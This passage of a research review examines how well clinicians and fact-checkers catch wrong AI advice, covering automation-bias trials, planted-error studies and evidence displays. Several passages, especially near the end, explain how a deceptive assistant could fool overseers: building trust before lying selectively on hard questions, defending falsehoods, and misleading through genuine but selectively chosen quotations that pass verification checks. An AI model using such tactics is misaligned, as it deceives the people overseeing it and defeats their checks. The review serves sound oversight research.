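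Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarize two reviews from the same year as finding that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, but that the effect varies widely and the risk of bias is substantial.

Better clinical decisions don't necessarily make patients healthier. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI system, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Reviewers judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when clinicians had the AI system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for clinician and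 clinic.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether an assisted clinician did well depends on what the clinician is compared with. The first two rows of the table show scores for the whole reasoning task, and the other rows show the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

| Trial | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | about 90% |
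| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

Comparing assisted people with people alone measures the uplift, which a hospital needs to know if a doctor will make the decision anyway. Comparing assisted people with the AI alone shows whether the doctor's involvement makes the answers more accurate. The strictest baseline is whichever of the two does better alone, since a combination that falls short of it is less accurate than leaving the task to the better one. Only the rheumatology students clearly beat that baseline.

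That pattern is common outside medicine too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

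The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the same kind of AI system 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

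Participants may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if participants got this feedback, and to do worse if they didn't. No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

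The accuracy formula shows what a person adds to an AI that could have answered alone. As before, *a* is the person's accuracy after right advice and *c* their accuracy after wrong advice:

assisted accuracy − *q* = (1 − *q*)·*c* − *q*·(1 − *a*)

The first term on the right is the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong AI answer, and the second is the share in which they replace a right one with a wrong one. In the rheumatology trial, the chatbot's top suggestion was right in 73 of 102 assessments, but students still gave a wrong diagnosis in eight of those. The overall totals imply that students reached the right diagnosis in 14 of the 29 assessments where the chatbot was wrong. With 14 corrections and eight new errors, the students were right in six more assessments than the chatbot.

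As the AI improves, a person has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. In the earlier example, the trusting judge caught 30% of false advice and the careful judge caught 75%. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, both scored 88.5%, which is 1.5 points below the AI alone. A person who scores below the AI alone may therefore still offer substantial protection against false advice.

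### Combining independent judgments

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from earlier studies, including studies of skin cancer and colonoscopy. The procedure was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

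This procedure is more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, but worse at rejecting wrong AI answers. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People whose own answer was correct kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice that contradicted it. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because the cases that the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people as well.

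The AI systems in these datasets were right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If both gaps stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. A hospital with a good, honest system should prefer the independent procedure for its accuracy, but that does not make it the better defense against a dishonest system. Its main appeal as a defense is that the AI never argues with anyone. A dishonest system could get a wrong answer accepted only on questions that people get wrong by themselves, though it might be able to identify those questions.

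### Why these trials say little about lies

Wrong advice affects overall accuracy even less in some medical trials than in the earlier example, where one answer in ten was wrong. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was right 97.7% of the time, so pathologists who catch every AI error would score 2.3 percentage points higher in accuracy than those who catch none. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI system's most serious alerts and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate.

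Statistics can also look reassuring because the AI is rarely wrong. In the lung trial, pathologists were right without AI but wrong with it in 0.6% of cases. But the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of cases. If the AI's advice was wrong in all of the cases where pathologists did worse with it, they gave up a right answer about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong.

The kidney trial has a similar problem. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If GPT-5 was wrong on these as often as on the rest, only about 16 of the 69 were followed by a wrong suggestion.

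Two ways of presenting AI advice can produce similar uplift even when people follow the AI's errors at very different rates. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one group saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, and another saw a ranked list of five. Uplift was 5.0 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 with the list, and neither was significant. Radiologists shown the single diagnosis followed GPT-4's wrong answer in 25% to 31% of assessments, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Those shown the list followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. The two groups did not face exactly the same errors, because GPT-4 was wrong on five cases in one format and seven in the other.

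When researchers do analyze wrong advice separately, they need to know how often people would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran during all of them, but doctors saw its suggestions in only some. With visible suggestions, their adjusted accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 62.3% without. (One author's affiliation is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

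When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the apparent over-reliance was therefore a mistake that doctors also made without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference estimates how much seeing the suggestion misled doctors, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

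Ordinary errors are also not chosen to mislead. In the rheumatology trial, 28 of the chatbot's 29 wrong top suggestions came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose symptoms had started four months earlier. The chatbot usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. Two students asked it about the age limit and kept their correct answer. Of the 34 students, one had chosen the juvenile disease before using the chatbot and 13 chose it afterward, while the share with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% to 52.9%.

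A lying assistant would have little reason to choose a falsehood that the patient's age exposes. The students' response suggests that less obvious lies could do more harm, but this evidence comes from one case and one kind of mistake. Estimating *c* precisely would take far more wrong advice than an ordinary assistant gives, so some researchers plant errors.

### The errors that the cardiologists noticed

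The cardiology trial comes closest to a claim about oversight. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that when cardiologists oversee such a system, its hallucinations (statements it has made up) "are most often identified". The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in seven patients' cases (6.5%). They could check the system's statements against the original scans and recordings, and their final assessments contained fewer errors than those of cardiologists working alone. This suggests that specialists with good records can catch some of an AI system's hallucinations and still benefit from its help.

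We can't say that the cardiologists noticed "most" of the hallucinations without knowing how many they missed. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations reported by the cardiologists using AMIE. The blinded specialists found significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments. If an unnoticed hallucination caused the errors in each of these, the cardiologists noticed seven of 21. If unnoticed hallucinations caused none of them, the cardiologists may have noticed all the hallucinations that mattered. The specialists' comments suggest that the truth is closer to the second case, since many kinds of error were about as common without AMIE. Settling the question would require an independent check of everything AMIE wrote.

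The claim also covers errors such as one in which AMIE reported a heart muscle abnormality that did not appear in the imaging report. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE acknowledged that the finding was not in the report. The cardiologists often found that it corrected itself this way when challenged. An assistant with something to gain from the false finding could have defended it instead.

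## Trials in which the AI's advice is made wrong on purpose

To plant errors, researchers replace an assistant's advice on some cases with a wrong answer. They then measure how far the judges' accuracy falls.

Most such experiments study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to aviation research. The tendency may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

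### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

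Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade to 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, but it still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures don't show exactly how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the gap could exist because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade. Participants may also have rejected wrong suggestions more often than the accuracy figures imply, since there were more than two grades and they could reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong grade.

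In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, which is a small sample, but the drop among inexperienced readers can't be due to harder scans.

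An AI system can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Wrong AI advice can change a clinician's decision even when the clinician reads the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology trainees saw wrong AI risk estimates for some breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the right BI-RADS grade, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A study that scored only the grades would count those cases as AI errors the trainees had caught.

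### Physicians with training in AI

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models and learned to evaluate AI output critically. They first reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

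Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was −14.0 points, with a confidence interval from −19.7 to −8.3. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

Both averages for the second group include three cases with no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, and the other three cases were just as difficult, the second group was right on only about 62% of the cases with errors, almost 29 points below the first group. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If 70% saw the planted errors and the rest were unaffected, accuracy fell by about 41 points among those who saw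 them.

The overall difference also depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If they had planted one error in the six cases instead of three, and physicians had responded to each error in the same way, the average would have fallen by only a third as much.

The trial cannot measure uplift, because no group worked without AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), also planned to give both groups ChatGPT-4o. The trial compared mostly good advice with advice that was wrong half the time, so we don't know whether the physicians who received errors would have done better alone. They scored 73.3%, close to the 74% that unassisted doctors scored in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but those were different doctors with different cases. Sánchez points out that the trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

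Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

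The remedy relies on other models detecting the error, which may be easy when researchers have planted it in advice that was originally right. It would be harder if the other models made the same mistake, or if a dishonest assistant chose a falsehood that they were likely to miss.

### Biased models and their explanations

An explanation might help people notice that advice is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing patients' breathing problems, and without AI they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw a heatmap of the parts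 of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

The researchers also trained some models to be systematically biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped a little.

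For a model that had learned to recognize old age, the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of the lungs, so a clinician could in principle have seen that the model was using irrelevant information. A dishonest assistant that wrote its own explanations would have no reason to reveal such a clue.

Because this experiment measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, it shows both how much a good model raised accuracy and how much a biased one lowered it. A trial of the good model alone would have found the modest gain and missed the much larger loss. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses would cancel out if about a fifth of the advice came from a biased model.

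### Measuring reliance case by case

Researchers can learn more if judges answer each question before seeing the advice and again afterward. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this with 223 dermatologists in an online study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made its advice wrong on five lesions, which they chose at random regardless of difficulty.

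| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures for data like these. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the right answer when the AI is right. Here it was 139 out of 1,384, or 10.0%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Here it was 487 out of 569, or 85.6%. An ideal judge would score 100% on both, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

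The relative self-reliance of 85.6% covers only cases in which the dermatologist was right at first. In another 546 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and then received wrong advice, and the final answer was right in only three. Across all cases with wrong advice, dermatologists' final answers were right 43.9% of the time. The catch rate would also be 43.9% if every other final answer agreed with the AI, but it may be somewhat higher because the researchers also scored ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong.

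Comparing cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, as in the mammography experiment, can be misleading. The dermatologists' final accuracy was 70.5% after right advice and 43.9% after wrong advice, a gap of almost 27 points. But the accuracy of their first answers had already differed by about 16 points, because the five lesions with wrong advice happened to be harder. Wrong advice lowered accuracy on those lesions by seven points, from 51.0% to 43.9%.

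*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which can blur the same distinction. By that definition, up to 625 of the dermatologists' final answers count as over-reliance. The dermatologist had given up a right answer in only 82 of those cases, and was wrong before seeing any advice in the other 543.

Right advice raised accuracy by three points, less than half as much as wrong advice lowered it. Accuracy still rose by one point overall, because right advice was almost four times as common. If right and wrong advice had been equally common, this assistant would have made the dermatologists less accurate.

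The truth advantage was at least 14 points, but it came from what the dermatologists already knew. Before they saw any advice, their answers already matched the right advice in 67.3% of cases and the wrong advice in at most 49.0%. After right advice, they corrected 10.0% of their wrong first answers, and after wrong advice, they gave up 14.4% of their right ones. In some of those 14.4%, they may only have become unsure and moved toward the middle of the scale. On average, they moved their ratings slightly further toward right advice than toward wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

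### Resisting bad advice and using good advice

People can resist bad advice by distrusting all advice, but then they lose the benefit of good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) examines this trade-off by reanalyzing five public datasets with 1,074 participants. Liu's "stress test" compares people's accuracy on the same cases before and after wrong advice, and separately measures how well they do when the advice is right.

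One dataset came from the dermatology study and another from a similar study in which 244 participants matched artworks to art periods, again with wrong advice on five of 24 cases. Wrong advice lowered accuracy much more in art (from 51.2% to 34.0%) than in dermatology (from 51.0% to 43.9%). The art participants were more willing to change their minds in both directions. Their relative AI reliance averaged 30.6%, and their relative self-reliance averaged 66.6%.

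In the art study, participants who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases with right advice (correlation −0.42). The correlation with accuracy on right-advice cases was stronger (−0.61) for how well people preserved their original accuracy under wrong advice. Many of the people who seemed good at spotting bad advice may simply have been reluctant to change any answer. Both correlations were weaker among dermatologists.

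This kind of caution does not necessarily give an assistant more reason to be honest. Suppose a judge becomes more skeptical, so that accuracy rises by 10 points after wrong advice and falls by 10 points after right advice. The truth advantage on two-option questions stays the same, but if the assistant is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy falls by 8 points. The truth advantage increases only if judges get better at telling good advice from bad.

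Teaching people about their own limits may not be enough to protect them from misleading advice. In a logical-reasoning study that Liu reanalyzed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately, but it made no clear difference to the accuracy of their answers after misleading advice. The estimated change was −1.4 points (confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

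The order of events may matter more. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. This may partly explain why the dermatologists, who answered first, lost much less accuracy than the radiologists in the mammography experiment appeared to lose. The tasks were also very different. In a trip-planning study, for example, misleading advice barely reduced accuracy, from 47.3% to 45.7%.

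### When a reliable assistant becomes unreliable

In a chess experiment that Liu reanalyzed, one group received good advice 80% of the time for 20 rounds and then 20% of the time for 10 more. Participants chose an advantageous move 69.6% of the time in the 10 rounds before the change, 20.8% in the five rounds after it, and 32.8% in the last five rounds.

The accuracy of their first choices, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, showed no comparable decline. The fall therefore came from the advice, although part of it came from losing good suggestions that had been helping them. Just after the change, they were about as accurate as they would have been if they had copied every suggestion.

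The partial recovery suggests that people can learn from a run of bad advice. But in this experiment, most of the advice after the change was bad. An assistant that lied only occasionally would give people much less to learn from.

### From planted errors to deliberate lies

Trials with planted errors measure how often people catch falsehoods when a researcher chose the falsehoods and their frequency, and the assistant did not try to defend them. People could catch a deliberate liar's falsehoods less often or more often.

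It could be lower because the dermatology researchers picked lesions at random, while a selective liar would favor questions that people already get wrong. On such questions, the dermatologists almost never rejected the false advice. An assistant might identify these questions by its own difficulty with them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on 158 patient records. Physicians tended to do better on the same cases as the models, with a correlation of 0.57 between physicians' performance and whether the models listed the right diagnosis among their top 10.

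A dishonest assistant can also choose how often to lie. Wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms, or on three of six cases, are far more than most useful assistants would give, and some participants may have become suspicious as the errors accumulated. A dishonest assistant could first build a long record of good advice, then lie only on the questions where lying would help it most. It could also defend its advice when a judge raised doubts, which is not possible with a planted error.

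Participants in these experiments usually had little reason to suspect deception. The mammography researchers deliberately built trust before introducing errors, and the radiologists' mistakes did not affect patients. People overseeing an AI they knew might lie could check its claims more carefully, with better tools and more time. They might catch more lies than these participants caught errors, but they might also reject more good advice.

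Researchers may also be better than an AI system at choosing convincing errors. Medical experts know which wrong diagnoses sound plausible to other doctors, while an assistant might have to learn this by trial and error. An assistant with a particular goal also can't always choose a question on which a lie would be hard to detect. If its goal is to get people to approve one faulty program, it has to lie about that program, even if the fault is easy to find.

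## Fact-checking experiments that vary what the assistant shows

Besides an answer, an assistant can give a judge the sources it found, quotations from them, its reasoning, or an estimate of its own confidence. Fact-checking is well suited to comparing these because much of the evidence is online and researchers can show different people different parts of the same AI output. They can then see which parts help people when the AI is right and which mislead them when it is wrong.

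### Explanations and source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people wrote using Wikipedia to fool other people. Some crowdworkers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, or both. A final group saw the claim with two explanations, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

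Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But GPT-3.5 reached the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims. On those, people who read its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people who saw only the claim.

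When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed facts that confirmed the claim. An assistant that lied on purpose would have good reason to avoid such contradictions.

Showing explanations both for and against a claim raised accuracy to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation in favor simply stated that he ranked third, and the explanation against stated that he ranked fifth. People in this group had no passages to check the explanations against.

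DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines and asked some whether they believed each one and others whether they would share it. Overall, fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

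ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer in their reanalysis, which put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. It called four true headlines false, and belief in those fell by almost 13 points. It was unsure about two false headlines, and belief in those rose by 9 points. Two headlines are very little evidence, but they suggest that an assistant might increase belief in a falsehood just by expressing uncertainty about it.

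### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the same choices with a stronger AI and many more examples. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini (then called Bard) gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and selected quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

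The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict as the AI's confidence. If 40 runs remained and 30 produced "accurate", the confidence was 0.75. This measure tracked the AI's accuracy fairly well.

Overall, the AI was more accurate than individual participants (87.7% compared with 75.1%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of participants was right on about 71%. Using the participants' vote on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, 1.6 percentage points above the AI alone. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

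### Ten versions of the same fact-check

The researchers then tried to help people with the uncertain sentences, using an assistant that was less accurate on them than the people were. They ran ten versions of the experiment, with an average of 72 participants in each. One group worked alone. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a one-turn "debate", two complete fact-checks side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Participants in every group could search the web themselves.

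Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose on sentences where the AI was right but did not change significantly where it was wrong.

Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdicts, but not the confidence score, were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the highest rate of any group. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Compared with people working alone, they agreed with the AI about 15 points more often when it was right and slightly over 15 points more often when it was wrong, so they trusted it more but were no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

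The debate made no significant difference in either case, and its overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten. But it was a weak test of debate, because the two fact-checks came from separate runs of a model that had not been trained to argue for a side, and neither responded to the other. Together they were also twice as long as the next longest form of help, so participants may have skipped much of the text. The result is therefore little evidence about debates in which the two sides answer each other, such as those in other experiments on COVID-19 and climate claims.

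### Practice and pay

The researchers reran the version with quotations to get enough ratings per sentence for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with experienced participants, the combined system reached 90.3% when people worked alone and 90.5% when they saw the quotations. Individuals working alone were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who had no help.

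Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working alone, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on these sentences than people who worked alone.

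### Evidence and explanations in newer experiments

In a similar task, 162 participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but incorrect ones that the researchers had told a language model to write. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula had picked as the best match for the answer's wording. A third saw an AI explanation.

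The researchers told this third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. They had actually instructed that AI to justify every answer, though it sometimes argued against wrong ones. This AI was therefore closer to a dishonest assistant than anything in the DeepMind study.

Accuracy was 85.7% with the whole article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences were not significant. But participants accepted 86.5% of the answers when they saw an explanation and only 64.7% when they saw the paragraphs. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that participants caught about 81% of the false answers with the paragraphs and 41% with the explanation, even though accuracy differed by only about two points.

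The table compares this experiment with the two earlier ones. The last column shows how much more often people's answers matched the AI's when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This difference is the truth advantage where people saw the AI's answer, but in the other cases it compares their answers with an AI answer they never saw.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Difference in agreement |
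|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| | Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| | One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| | Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| | Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 33 points |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 43 points |
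| | The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 31 points |
| Irons and colleagues | Whole article | about 91% | about 74% | 65 points |
| | Matching paragraphs | about 84% | about 81% | 65 points |
| | AI explanation | about 98% | about 41% | 39 points |

In all three studies, source material without the AI's explanation gave a larger difference in agreement than the explanation did. In the study by Si and colleagues, the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the claim alone did, probably because those people had no other information. In the DeepMind study, people could do their own research, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were when working alone.

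Explanations may do less harm when people can easily check the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let 208 participants open two source documents beside each AI verdict on a claim. Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. But participants given an explanation read less, and only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

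Participants in that study could also choose to "do more research" instead of using a verdict, which is harder for people who need an answer immediately. The researchers did not reveal where the documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. A dishonest assistant could exploit this by choosing passages full of numbers.

A chatbot that fact-checks more accurately can persuade people more, even about headlines it gets wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Each chatbot used either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and expressed matching political views, but also consulted independent fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots labeled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

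Participants' trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about the same amount when a chatbot wrongly called it false. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Colored badges showed each chatbot's political leaning, yet a chatbot whose politics differed from the participant's was almost as persuasive as one whose politics matched. Knowing that a source is biased may therefore do little to protect people when its verdict is wrong.

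### What a dishonest fact-checker could do

The quotations in the DeepMind study did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, but the study did not include an AI that tried to deceive people. The AI had learned from people's attempts to check facts correctly, and it was not rewarded for getting a false verdict accepted. In an online discussion of the study, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues acknowledged that more capable systems could learn to deceive their overseers.

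As a safeguard, a program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. Participants saw this guarantee in the interface, along with a warning that the evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". They also read in the instructions that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of what it told them.

An AI that makes an honest mistake may find the right quotations and then misread them, so people who see only the quotations can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right and did not check whether its evidence was sound. A dishonest AI, by contrast, would choose quotations because they support the false verdict.

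For example, a sample fact-check in the paper uses three sources to confirm that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. A health website gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day, and a US government database lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. A scientific article ranks strawberries among the fruits richest in vitamin C, but describes their content as "highly variable" and generally between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams.

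An assistant could mislead people into rejecting this true statement by leaving out the database and the article's ranking. People would then read that they need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries may contain as little as 5 mg. Both quotations would be genuine, so they would pass the program's check. Many people already know that strawberries contain vitamin C, and others could look it up, but an assistant that deceives through selective quotation would choose less familiar subjects.

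The finding of no harm is uncertain even for honest errors, because the study had only about 70 people in each group and could easily have missed a drop of five points. People who saw the quotations were right on only 64.0% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, and they gave the AI's wrong label on the other 36%. People without any help were right on 61.5% of the same sentences, so most of the first group's accuracy came from their own knowledge and research. The result therefore doesn't show that quotations would help people catch an assistant that lies.

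### Misleading people with true statements

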